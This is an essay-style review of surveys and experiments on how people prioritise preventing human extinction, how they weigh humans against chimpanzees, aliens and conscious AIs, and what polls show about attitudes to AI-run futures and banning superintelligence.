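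However, the experiment was a weak test of that idea, because the share of people whose threshold was above their own estimate was only about 12 percentage points lower in the group that answered the city question. Even if 12% of that group had moved a full point towards preventing extinction on the priority scale, the average would have risen by 0.12. The observed rise was 0.10, with a margin of error of about 0.18. The results are therefore compatible both with no effect and with people adjusting their priorities in line with their thresholds.

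The lower thresholds may not have reflected a real change of mind either. Someone who has just given a figure for one city can see that the figure for the whole world should be lower, and may give a lower one to be consistent.

The lesson changed neither thresholds nor priorities, but it reduced the median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12% to 5%. Coleman and colleagues had expected the lesson to make more people see extinction as likely enough to be the top priority, but fewer did. The examples may have made people more comfortable with small probabilities, as the lightning example did in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up survey.

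Coleman and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, or may already have been reasoning roughly this way. The second suggestion is hard to believe. A 22% chance of losing 8 billion people amounts to almost 1.8 billion expected deaths, and a much smaller threat would surely justify an urgent response. People could still be reasoning by expected value if they thought that almost none of the risk was preventable, but most participants disagreed.

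The 2018 survey also found that people who thought extinction more likely wanted the government to give preventing it only slightly more priority (*r* = 0.18 for extinction within 100 years). Their estimates of how likely extinction was predicted only about 3% of the variation in their answers about priority.

### Why the two control groups disagreed

The two control groups in these experiments answered on the same scale, but one leaned towards prioritising extinction prevention (+0.54) and the other towards the other issues (−0.68). The gap of 1.22 points, about 0.85 standard deviations, is far larger than the effect of the city question or the lesson.

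Question order could explain it. In the experiment with the lesson, participants estimated the likelihood of extinction, then said how likely it would have to be to come first, and then set priorities. By that point, 61% of the control group had given an estimate below their own threshold, and they may have wanted to be consistent. In the city experiment, participants set priorities before they estimated the likelihood, so they had no such answers to be consistent with. The 2024 participants also estimated the likelihood before they ranked the eight issues, and they too put extinction fairly low.

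The wording could also matter. The city experiment described a danger that would kill the entire world's population, and its priority question mentioned "the entire human population being killed". The other experiment referred more abstractly to human extinction. The samples also differed, though both came from Prolific and the studies were only two months apart. The two averages are nearly mirror images around the scale's midpoint, so scoring the scale backwards in one study would produce the same pattern. Coleman and colleagues have published their data, so this should be easy to check.

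Randomly assigning people to different question orders would settle whether order matters. Until someone does this, it's unclear whether Americans on average give extinction more or less priority than ordinary social issues.

### What people say they would pay

Studies of willingness to pay ask people about their own money, so people face a trade-off that they don't face in the question about world income. The closest examples are about pandemics, asteroids and nuclear war, and most of the dangers they describe would be far less severe than extinction.

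Perry-Duxbury, Himmler and colleagues (2022), in *Willingness to pay for health gains*, surveyed about 3,000 people in six European countries in early 2018, before COVID-19. They asked how much extra tax people would pay for an international system that detects disease outbreaks early. Respondents marked the monthly amounts on a list that they would definitely pay and those they definitely would not, then wrote down an exact figure in between. The table shows the average amounts they offered for four versions of the danger.

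| Risk of infection | Result of infection | Average monthly offer |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 4% to 2% | A year of worse health | €17.35 |
| Falls from 4% to 2% | Immediate death | €17.76 |
| Falls from 60% to 20% | A year of worse health | €20.25 |
| Falls from 60% to 20% | Immediate death | €24.23 |

When the disease caused a year of worse health, people offered on average only 17% more for a risk reduction 20 times as large. For the small risk reduction, they offered almost the same amount whether the disease made people ill or killed them. Dividing the offers by the expected health benefits values a year in full health at about €30,000 in the mildest version and about €25 in the most severe. A government that used these figures could justify very different budgets depending on which version it chose.

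Anchoring may explain some of this. Everyone saw the mildest version first, and people may have adjusted their later answers only slightly from their first. The averages also depend on which answers researchers discard. Perry-Duxbury and colleagues left out very large offers, as well as offers of zero from people who thought the government should pay.

When people say how much they would pay to reduce a threat, they may be expressing how strongly they feel about it, much as they would on a scale from 1 to 7, rather than naming a real price. In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, the average offers for 16 public health and environmental issues closely followed simple ratings of each issue's importance. People also offered somewhat more when humans had caused the harm than when nature had, which suggests that they might pay more to prevent a nuclear war than an equally deadly asteroid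 impact.

The average offer in the mildest version was about 0.6% of respondents' average household income. Coleman and colleagues' median participant wanted to spend 11% of world income, but the danger was much greater and most of the money would come from other people.

People may also pay less to escape a danger when everyone shares it. In *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, Manghi and Di Cagno (2026) gave 91 participants in Rome €20 each and a 5% chance of losing it. In one condition, a separate random draw decided whether each person lost the money, while in the other, a single draw decided for everyone. Participants stated the most they would pay to remove the risk, and the computer then drew a random price. If their offer was higher than the price, they paid the price and were safe, so they had nothing to gain by misstating their maximum.

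Participants offered less money for protection when the draw was shared, although the probability and the loss were the same. They can't have been hoping that others would pay for them, since each payment protected only the person who made it. Perhaps a loss hurts less when nobody else is better off. Everyone would share the danger of extinction, but the result may not apply there because losing €20 along with others is very different from dying along with them.

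For real global risks, people also have a reason to let others pay. A talk published by the Australian Treasury (2026) gives this as one reason governments are likely to spend too little on preventing extinction, since every country benefits no matter which one pays. Future generations would benefit too, but they have no say in today's budgets.

Researchers studying attitudes to asteroid risk usually ask about public money. In *Popular Impact* (Melamed, Rao and colleagues, 2023), British and American respondents divided up an imaginary budget for disaster management. On average, they gave about 10.5% to protection from asteroids, and 3% more at the end of the survey, even though they recognised that impacts are very rare. Respondents who overestimated the danger were more supportive of this protection.

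Asteroid monitoring ranks even higher when people compare it only with NASA's other tasks. It came first in a Pew Research Center survey of 10,329 American adults, *Americans Want Space Program to Focus on Asteroids and Climate* (2023), where 60% called it a top priority, compared with 12% for sending people to the Moon. NASA's budget request for that year gave planetary defence about 0.5% of the total. These results don't contradict the low rank of extinction among social issues, because it is much easier to outrank a Moon landing than to outrank hospitals.

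Economists have calculated what people should be willing to pay to reduce existential risk from AI, rather than asking them. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* uses American policymakers' value of roughly $10 million per life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction.

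The value of a life is useful for small risks but gives strange results for large ones. Removing the median participant's 5% chance of extinction would be worth $500,000 per person, which is more than most people could pay. The choice of value also matters for cheaper projects. Darden's *Evaluating investments in asteroid detection* reports that when researchers assessed two telescopes that could detect dangerous asteroids, costing $700 million and $800 million, the value they assigned to each life mattered more than anything else in the calculation.

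*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues that the ordinary benefits to people alive today already justify doing more about global catastrophes. It also argues that projects aimed mainly at humanity's long-term prospects should receive public money only if people today are willing to pay for them. This rule would be difficult to apply if the amounts people say they would pay change as easily as their answers about disease outbreaks.

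### Voters who expect extinction

Voters can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without considering it a top issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of all respondents, 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI.

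By these figures, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and named AI. That is about one in thirteen of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Because the figures are rounded, the difference could be close to zero. So people who believe that AI will probably end humanity seem hardly more likely than others to treat it as a top political issue.

Voters may still care about extinction. With only two choices, someone very worried about it could pick the cost of living and healthcare, especially if no candidate offers a way to prevent it. Voters may also have used "likely" loosely or had a distant future in mind.

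Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger from AI will seem theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. Jain compares it to abortion, where polls didn't show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. AI also comes to mind less readily than other threats. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports that about 17% of British adults picked AI from a list of possible causes of extinction, but only 9% named it without prompting.

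The 6% may already be out of date. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that awareness is rising faster than in the previous two years, possibly because of AI progress and incidents with rogue AI systems over the summer.

### Why people don't put extinction first

One explanation is that people want to help those who are suffering now. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested ways of talking about AI risk on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children did best, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This explanation fits with healthcare and poverty being at the top of the ranking, but not with car crashes, which kill and injure people every day, being last. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study this motive rigorously.

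Doubt that anything would work is a weaker explanation, at least in its simplest form. When Coleman and colleagues asked whether humanity could do anything to reduce the risk at least slightly, 92.4% said yes. Participants thought governments could do a lot if they wanted to. They rated governments' ability at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 3.04 for ordinary citizens.

But "at least slightly" could mean a tiny reduction in risk. A large programme that lowered the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. About 60 million people die each year, so better healthcare that prevented 1% of those deaths would save 600,000 people in its first year and 1.2 million within two years. Someone who expected these results could put healthcare first and still be maximising expected value. To find out whether people reason like this,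 researchers would have to ask them how much of the risk society could remove, and at what cost.

Economic theory offers another explanation. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that people who acknowledge a high risk of extinction have less reason to invest in preventing it, because they are less likely to be around to benefit. In a simple version of their model, with a constant population and a constant yearly extinction risk *M*, the future is worth 1/*M* years of present welfare, which is 1,000 years if *M* is 0.1% and 100 years if *M* is 1%. Lowering this year's risk by 0.1 percentage points is therefore worth one year of present welfare if *M* is 0.1%, but only a tenth of a year if *M* is 1%.

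This may be true of perfectly rational planners, but the surveys show little sign of it. If ordinary people thought this way, those who expected extinction should have given its prevention less priority, but in the 2018 survey they gave it slightly more.

Coleman and colleagues think a plausible explanation is that people's priorities are relatively fixed, so new ways of thinking about probability don't change them. This is doubtful, because the control groups' priorities differed by more than a point between two similar samples, perhaps because of question order. It seems more likely that many people form an opinion on the spot, without basing it on the probabilities they have just given. In the 2018 survey, 49 participants commented that they rarely or never think about human extinction.

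People may also have good reasons not to follow expected value. On Bostrom's estimate of ten million billion future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would be worth 10,000 lives, and so better than saving 9,000 people for certain. Many people would find that absurd, and some philosophers agree. But rejecting expected value doesn't always make preventing extinction less important. Someone who especially wants to avoid the worst outcomes should give it more priority, while someone who wants to be sure of doing some good should give it less. And no reasonable principle explains why a third of the 2022 sample agreed that extinction should come first and then set a threshold above their own estimate.

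The high thresholds themselves may be easier to defend. "The very highest priority" could suggest something like wartime mobilisation, with schools and hospitals coming second. It isn't obviously unreasonable to reserve that for a 30% chance of extinction and still want a tenth of the world's income spent on preventing it.

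## Experiments weighing humans against AIs, animals and other minds

In online experiments, most American adults would save a human rather than a chimpanzee, even if the chimpanzee were just as intelligent. Their preference for humans over intelligent aliens is weaker. Surveys also find much less support for protecting conscious AIs than for protecting humans, but many people doubt that an AI could feel anything, so this gap doesn't prove that people favour humans simply for being human. No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether people find it acceptable for AIs at least as happy as humans to replace humanity.

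### How to test for a preference for humans

Researchers can test whether people favour humans as such by asking them to choose between a human and another being that feels at least as much and thinks at least as well. Someone who cares only about welfare and mental capacity has no reason to prefer the human. People who still choose the human may be loyal to their own group, as parents put their own children first without thinking them more valuable than other children. Or they may believe that humans matter more in themselves, which would mean that even an alien should put humans first.

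People may also choose a human over an AI because they don't believe the AI is conscious, even when researchers tell them it is. Few people doubt that a chimpanzee feels pain, so comparing humans with animals is a much better test of whether people favor humans simply for being human.

### Chimpanzees as intelligent as humans

Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019) found in *The moral standing of animals* that people value some species less than others, even after researchers account for beliefs about the animals' intelligence and sentience (the capacity to have good and bad experiences). *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) went further by specifying the mental capacities.

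In their first experiment, participants chose which of two individuals with the same deadly disease should get the medicine. The candidates were chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans, each with either "lower" or "higher" mental capacity. The researchers told participants that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same capacities, and that all the candidates could suffer equally. A second experiment added chimpanzees whose minds scientists had enhanced to the human level or beyond. About 250 Americans took part in each experiment.

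| Choice | Save the human | Either is equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, both at the higher level | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| First experiment, chimpanzee more capable | 66% | 20% | 14% |
| Second experiment, equal capacities | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| Second experiment, chimpanzee more capable | 53% | 18% | 29% |

Participants' doubts about the chimpanzees' mental capacities can't explain the first experiment's results. The researchers asked participants to rate the mental capacities of the humans and chimpanzees, and excluded those who rated the chimpanzees lower than humans described as equally capable. The pattern stayed the same when they also excluded people who thought the chimpanzees suffered less.

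Mental capacity still mattered. In the second experiment, giving the chimpanzee the better mind reduced the share who saved the human from 70% to 53%, which is not clearly more than half. Even then, nearly twice as many people chose the human as the chimpanzee.

Participants also gave more weight to intelligence when choosing which of two chimpanzees to save than when choosing between two humans. In the second experiment, 62% would save the more capable chimpanzee, but only 51% would save the more capable human.

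Some philosophers argue that all humans deserve special protection because humans typically have advanced minds, even if some individuals don't. On this view, members of any other intelligent species would deserve the same protection. Researchers tested whether people think this way in an experiment with 559 participants, using imaginary aliens called Atlans. One group read that typical Atlans were as intelligent as humans, and another that typical Atlans had only basic mental capacities. Across four choices between humans and Atlans of varying ability, 55% of the first group and 60% of the second favoured the human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a third group, which chose between humans and monkeys, 85% favoured the human.

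### Why aliens did better than monkeys

The gap between aliens and monkeys is surprising because the individuals had similar abilities. In a later experiment with 249 people, 57% were willing to harm a monkey to help a human, but only 35% would harm an Atlan. Participants rated typical monkeys and typical Atlans similarly for mental capacity and likeness to humans. The researchers had suspected that people are biased specifically against beings they think of as animals, and these results fit that idea.

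If they are right, the chimpanzee experiments exaggerate how strongly people would favour humans over other kinds of minds, including artificial ones. We eat animals and experiment on them, which gives us reasons to think of them as lesser beings. Those reasons don't apply to Atlans. But people lose nothing by being fair to imaginary aliens, and they might be less generous to a real species that competed with humans.

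*We are the Earthworms! Aliens Using 3R on Humans* asked people who work in animal research to imagine superior aliens experimenting on humans. This is a good test of whether people would accept their own rules if humans were the weaker species. But the study was exploratory and qualitative, so it can't show how common any view is.

### Loyalty or special human worth

*Humans first* varied the rescuer's species to separate loyalty to one's own species from a belief that humans have special worth. In one experiment, an accident had trapped humans and chimpanzees of similar ability, and a single rescuer could bring food to only one group. Among participants who read about a human rescuer, 79% said the food should go to the humans, while 60% of those who read about a chimpanzee rescuer said it should go to the chimpanzees.

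If loyalty were the only motive, the two figures should have been about equal. If most people believed that everyone should put humans first, they would have told the chimpanzee to feed the humans. But participants had to choose one side, so some of these answers may come from people with no preference.

In a further experiment, 214 people could answer that the rescuer should flip a coin. The experiment involved humans, Atlans and a second alien species, the Bredlans, all with equally advanced minds.

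| Rescuer and choice | Save the human | Flip a coin | Save the alien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choosing between a human and an Atlan | 56% | 43% | 1% |
| Atlan choosing between a human and an Atlan | 14% | 46% | 40% |
| Atlan choosing between a human and a Bredlan | 18% | 72% | 10% |

The last row is the best test of whether people think humans matter more in themselves, because an Atlan has no reason to be loyal to either a human or a Bredlan. Nearly three quarters of participants wanted the Atlan to flip a coin, and the average answer leaned only slightly towards the human.

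We can use the other two rows to estimate roughly how much loyalty matters. Suppose the 14% who wanted an Atlan to save the human over another Atlan think humans are worth more. They would presumably want a human rescuer to save the human too, so they would account for 14 of the 56 percentage points in the top row. That leaves 42 points, close to the 40% who thought an Atlan should save another Atlan, as we would expect if the rest of the 56% believe that everyone should put their own species first. On this estimate, loyalty explains about three quarters of the preference for humans over intelligent aliens. With only about 100 people in each group, each figure could be off by about 10 points.

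Caviola and colleagues count both motives as speciesism, because in both cases species matters apart from mental capacity. But the two lead to different views of AI succession. Someone who believes in loyalty to one's own species could think that humans should resist being replaced and that AIs would be right to put other AIs first, whereas someone who believes in special human worth would think that the AIs should step aside.

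### Children and adults

Children favour humans over animals much less than adults do. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked 622 people, both adults and children aged 5 to 9, to choose between saving humans and saving dogs or pigs. Almost all adults chose to save one human even over 100 animals. Many children valued a dog's life as much as a human's. Children cared less about pigs, but most still chose to save ten pigs over one human.

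Perhaps children care less about intelligence. To test this, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (*Becoming Speciesist*, 2025) told American and Spanish participants, including children aged 6 to 10, a story in which magical snow had made some people and monkeys very smart and others much less so. All of them could feel pain and emotions equally. Two boats were sinking, and participants could save only one. The table shows average answers on a scale from −1 (everyone saves the person) to +1 (everyone saves the monkey), where 0 means no overall preference.

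| Choice | American adults | American children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart person or less smart monkey | −0.77 | +0.12 | −0.71 | −0.27 |
| Smart person or equally smart monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Smart person or monkey smarter than any human | −0.20 | +0.41 | −0.09 | +0.45 |

Children favoured humans less than adults did even when the person and the monkey were equally smart, so a lack of interest in intelligence can't fully explain the difference. The preference for humans seems to strengthen as people grow up, at least in these two countries. But children may also just be fond of animals. The American children were, if anything, slightly more likely to save an ordinary monkey than a smart person, which neither valuing intelligence nor caring equally about everyone would explain.

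The monkey in the last row, which was smarter than any human, is the closest these experiments come to a superintelligent AI. In both countries, the adults' preference for the person weakened so much that it could be due to chance. The children clearly preferred the monkey. Intelligence may partly make up for not being human, but participants could also have wanted to save the monkey because it was unique or because it might do great things.

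This result doesn't mean that people would accept a superintelligent AI in place of a human. The monkey posed no threat, everyone knew it could feel, and saving it meant the death of one human at most.

### Which AIs people care about

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports results from AIMS, a repeated survey on AI, morality and sentience. The survey covered 3,500 American adults in all, in one wave in 2021 and two in 2023. One 2023 wave included statements about sentient AIs, and the other included the same statements about AIs in general. The table shows how many people agreed.

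| Statement | AIs in general | Sentient AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Torturing them is wrong | 61% | 76% |
| They deserve respect | 56% | 71% |
| Welfare standards should protect their well-being | 43% | 58% |
| They deserve to be in the "moral circle" | 36% | 45% |
| They should have legal rights | 27% | 38% |

Respondents could agree that torturing an AI is wrong without giving up anything for it or thinking that it has feelings. Only 19% believed that any existing AI was sentient, yet 61% objected to torturing AIs in general. Some of them may have been thinking of future AIs, while others may think torture is bad for the torturer's character. The agree-or-disagree format may also have inflated agreement.

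The comparison between the two columns isn't a true experiment either. Different people answered in each wave, and the wave about AIs in general had more questions about the dangers of AI, which could have made respondents less sympathetic.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that sentience matters. In four experiments with 2,702 people, the researchers described an AI as sentient, autonomous (able to govern itself), both or neither. Describing it as sentient did more to increase moral concern for AIs, while describing it as autonomous did more to make AI seem threatening. An AI that took humanity's place would presumably need a great deal of autonomy, so even people who believed it was conscious might fear it too much to welcome it.

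Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, tested how 11 features of AIs affect how wrong people think it is to harm them. In a conjoint experiment, 1,163 participants judged descriptions of AIs that combined these features in different ways, which let the researchers estimate the effect of each feature while the others varied. All 11 features made participants think it was more wrong to harm the AI. A human-like body and social qualities such as expressing emotions, cooperating and making moral judgments were among the features with the largest effects.

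A human-like body may have an effect because people care more about beings that look like them, or because a machine with a face and hands seems more likely to have feelings. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations unless researchers also know how conscious each AI seemed to participants.

In the AIMS survey, too, people cared most about the AIs that were most like humans. Respondents rated how much moral concern they thought they should show each kind of AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. Exact digital copies of human brains averaged 3.43, digital copies of animals 3.07, and complex language algorithms 2.90. Video game characters had the lowest average, at 2.46.

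Concern for most types of AI rose between 2021 and 2023, but agreement with general statements about sentient AIs didn't clearly change. Anthis and colleagues planned to keep repeating the survey. The 2023 answers came only months after the release of ChatGPT, so they may poorly reflect current views, since AI is now far more capable and more widely used.

### Conscious AIs compared with humans and animals

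*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. It asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake, and defined "subjective experience" as the ability to perceive and feel things from a single point of view, including pleasure and pain.

| Group | Public, strongly agree | Public, agree at least somewhat | AI researchers, strongly agree | AI researchers, agree at least somewhat |
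|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 88% | 96% | 88% | 98% |
| Animals | 73% | 91% | 56% | 91% |
| Businesses | 17% | 49% | 13% | 47% |
| AI with subjective experience | 16% | 43% | 11% | 46% |
| AI without subjective experience | 7% | 22% | 3% | 12% |

Among the public, 88% strongly agreed for humans and 16% for AI with subjective experience. The gap is smaller if we include people who agreed somewhat, but it's still more than 50 percentage points. AI researchers gave similar answers but felt less strongly about animals.

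People may support AI less than animals because they feel closer to living things or know from experience that animals suffer. They may also see conscious AI as a threat, since 59% of the public thought it would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without subjective experience. A preference for humans can't be the only reason for the low support for AI, because animals aren't human either. Intelligence is also an unlikely explanation, since few people would expect a conscious AI to be less intelligent than a chicken.

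Doubt about whether AI can have subjective experience probably matters too, even though the question referred to AI *with* subjective experience. The median member of the public gave a 25% chance that no AI would ever have it. On a separate question, the median respondent said people would need to be 67% confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. Someone who held that view but was only 50% confident would give the AI no weight, even if they didn't think humans were special.

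Support was higher when Dreksler and colleagues asked people to suppose they were confident that an AI had subjective experience. About 49% of the public then agreed that it should be "respected and treated the same as other people", while 33% disagreed. This was a different question from the one about welfare, so the emphasis on confidence may not explain the higher support. Still, the result suggests that many people are open, at least in principle, to treating a conscious AI as an equal.

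### Arguing for the equality of digital humans

Another experiment shows that it is hard to convince people that a machine can feel. Researchers asked 400 Americans to imagine digital humans, complete computer simulations of human bodies and brains, and told them that these would have exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as biological humans. Participants still rated digital humans' capacity to suffer at 54 on average, compared with 87 for chimpanzees, on a scale from 0 to 100 where 100 meant the same as a typical human.

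Participants also rated how bad it would be to harm each being, with 100 meaning as bad as harming a typical human. Digital humans scored 44, about half as much as chimpanzees (84). Participants thought digital humans would be considerably more intelligent than chimpanzees, so intelligence can't explain the lower score.

By a rough estimate, doubt about whether digital humans can suffer might explain slightly more than half of the gap between the maximum rating for the badness of harm and the rating they received. For a given kind of being, each additional point for the capacity to suffer went with about 0.65 more points for the badness of harm. Digital humans were rated 46 points below the maximum for the capacity to suffer, which would predict a harm rating about 30 points below the maximum. The actual harm rating was 56 points below. The rest of the gap could reflect loyalty to biological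 humans, a belief in their special worth or a dislike of machines. However, doubt could explain a larger share, because imprecise ratings probably make the link between suffering and harm look weaker than it is.

Each participant then had a short conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to argue that harming either chimpanzees or digital humans was as bad as harming typical humans. After four rounds, people who had discussed digital humans raised their rating of how bad it was to harm digital humans from 44 to 57, and their rating of digital humans' capacity to suffer rose from 54 to 64. Among those who had discussed chimpanzees, the harm rating rose only from 84 to 88, but it had less room to rise.

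If the same link of 0.65 points applies, the change in beliefs about suffering would account for about half of the change in views about harm. But some participants may have changed their answers to be agreeable. Right after a chatbot had argued for higher ratings over four messages, the researchers showed participants their earlier ratings and invited them to change any that no longer matched their views. They planned to contact participants again after about a month to see whether the change had lasted.

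### Replacing humanity with happy AIs

Participants in these studies never compared a human future with an equally good AI future. In the rescue experiments, humanity survives whatever they choose. Someone who would flip a coin to decide whether to save a human or an Atlan might still hate the idea of a universe without humans, while someone who would always save the human might not mind if humanity faded away peacefully and left good successors.

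People's views about killing could also distort their answers. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022) describes a study in which 918 people judged whether it was right to kill ten individuals to develop a vaccine that would save 100 others of the same species. Participants opposed this much more strongly for humans than for animals, and 65% said it would never be right to kill ten humans, however many other humans this would save. If a scenario involved AIs killing people to replace them, the killing alone would probably make most participants object, so their answers would reveal little about how they value human and AI lives.

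People may also take another being's suffering seriously without thinking that its life could make up for the loss of a human one. In *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025) found that, after accounting for how much mind people saw in each victim, a preference for humans affected judgments about killing more than judgments about suffering. If the same is true of AIs, asking people whether it is wrong to make AIs suffer would be a poor way to learn whether they would accept AIs as replacements for humans.

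A direct experiment could avoid the killing by asking participants to compare a future in which humans survive with an equally good one in which they choose to die out and leave successors. The successors would be conscious AIs in some versions and intelligent aliens in others. If participants accepted the aliens but not the AIs, their objection would come from doubt about the AIs' consciousness or a dislike of machines rather than a general preference for humans. Researchers could also make the successors happier in some versions to see how much extra happiness would make up for the loss of humanity.

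People may favor a human future out of loyalty to their own species or because they think humans matter more in themselves. To tell these motives apart, researchers could ask which future a neutral alien should hope for, as in the experiment with the Atlan rescuer. People who are only loyal should have no preference, while those who think humans matter more should still choose the human future.

Even then, some participants might choose humans only because humans were there first. The researchers could check this by describing a planet where conscious AIs have lived for thousands of years and are about to be replaced by equally happy humans. Anyone who objects as strongly to that replacement as to the replacement of humans is attached to whichever civilisation already exists.

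## Opinion polls on futures run by AI

In November 2026, Blue Rose Research polled Americans about AI-run futures in which nothing goes wrong, and about two thirds took a negative view. Such polls are much rarer than polls about whether AI might end humanity. The latter find widespread worry, but whether someone fears a disaster doesn't show whether they would object to AI rule that went well.

### Futures in which nothing goes wrong

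Teslo reports these results from the Blue Rose poll:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| Take a negative view of an AI-run future | 67% |
| Reject a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

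Sixty-eight percent of respondents said they wanted humans to make *all* major decisions. That position rules out even letting an AI set interest rates.

Respondents were less united about preventing superintelligent AI altogether. At least 13% would push the button but didn't say that no superintelligent agents should exist. Some of them may want only to delay the technology, or may accept superintelligent agents that take orders from humans. At least 8% disliked the idea of an AI-run future but didn't reject life in a world run by superintelligent AI. They may have been unsure, or may expect to put up with a world they don't like.

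Part of the objection may be about jobs. Only 20% welcomed a world without work, and 15% were unsure. An earlier Blue Rose poll of 12,000 Americans, described in Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, had a similar result. Even among younger people and non-voters, the most enthusiastic groups, fewer than 30% thought it would be good to be free to pursue their interests while AI did almost all paid work. Many respondents thought that jobs give people dignity and purpose. But AI could do all the work while elected humans made the decisions, or make the decisions while humans kept their jobs, so the answers about work don't show how people would feel about AI rule if they could keep working.

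Teslo thinks most people sense that these futures would slowly take away the influence they now have through their labour and their place in institutions, which some researchers call "gradual disempowerment". Teslo also argues that the public is being asked to accept a chance of extinction, which Anthropic's head of alignment has put above 10%, in return for a future it doesn't want. If people really would prefer the present to a successful AI future, then even a tiny risk of extinction is not worth taking. But the results in the table don't establish that preference, because they are about power and work, and people may value other things AI could bring, such as cures for diseases.

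Blue Rose's politics are another reason for caution. ITIF called Blue Rose's March 2026 report on AI a Democratic Party messaging document because the aim, according to the last slide, was to find the rhetoric that most increases support for Democrats. A firm looking for effective messages may choose questions that bring out discontent. Still, the March results were mixed. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 57% of 6,594 people thought AI was moving too fast, but also found the nearly even split between optimists and pessimists.

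### The benefits and risks of superhuman AI

A 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, also asked about the benefits. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the answers of 2,000 American adults. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as AI that would far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to the description, it could outmanoeuvre human organisations and coordinate complex global systems better than human-led institutions. Respondents also read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

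Most respondents accepted arguments on both sides. The table shows how many called each item a good reason to develop superhuman AI or a good reason not to.

| Reason to develop it | Share | Reason not to develop it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving all major scientific challenges | 67% | Potential extinction of humanity | 66% |
| Creating abundance | 66% | AI becoming impossible to control | 66% |
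| Competing with other countries | 59% | Replacing human decision-making | 65% |
| Ending disease, ageing and death | 58% | Concentration of power in its creators | 65% |
| Enabling space colonisation | 56% | Improving beyond human intervention | 64% |
| Expanding human capabilities | 53% | Transforming society and values | 61% |

About as many people objected to AI replacing human decision-making as to AI causing human extinction. This doesn't mean that they consider the two equally bad, because a person can call both "very good" reasons not to build something while thinking one is far worse.

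23% called the potential extinction of humanity a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. A few may think the risk is too small to matter or may not mind extinction. More likely, the scale confused people. It ran from "very good reason not to develop" to "very bad", and anyone who thinks extinction is very bad could easily pick the wrong end. Among respondents who knew little about what AI can do, 48% called extinction a good reason, compared with 79% of those who knew a lot. Careless reading could lower scores on both questions, so the true share who see extinction as a reason not to develop superhuman AI is probably well above 66%.

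Overall, 64% of respondents wanted either no superhuman AI or none until someone confirms that it can be controlled and made safe. Another 16% would let companies develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Only 30% said it should never be developed. Many people therefore seem willing to live alongside a superhuman AI if humans stay in control of it.

### How many people would forbid superintelligence

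Four surveys measured outright opposition to superhuman or superintelligent AI, and the results range from under a third of respondents to over two thirds.

| Survey | Position | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Superhuman AI should never be developed | 30% |
| Blue Rose, November 2026 | No superintelligent AI agents should exist | 45% |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% |
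| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Support a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | 68% |

Opinion may have hardened between 2025 and 2026, but the three surveys from autumn 2026 also differ by 23 points. The answer options probably matter a lot. In the 2025 survey, people could choose to wait until the technology is safe, which appeals to anyone who is worried but wants the benefits. The bill combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so someone who wanted only the pause had to support or reject both. Common Dreams, which reports the Data for Progress result, puts opposition to the bill at 25%.

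Bryson Gillette's September survey asked 1,000 registered voters about *companies* building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. A voter who trusts a public laboratory more than OpenAI could oppose that without opposing superintelligence itself. The two September surveys also covered only voters, while the others covered all adults.

### Worry that AI will end humanity

In April 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Later polls have used similar but rarely identical questions.

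| Poll | What people judged | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
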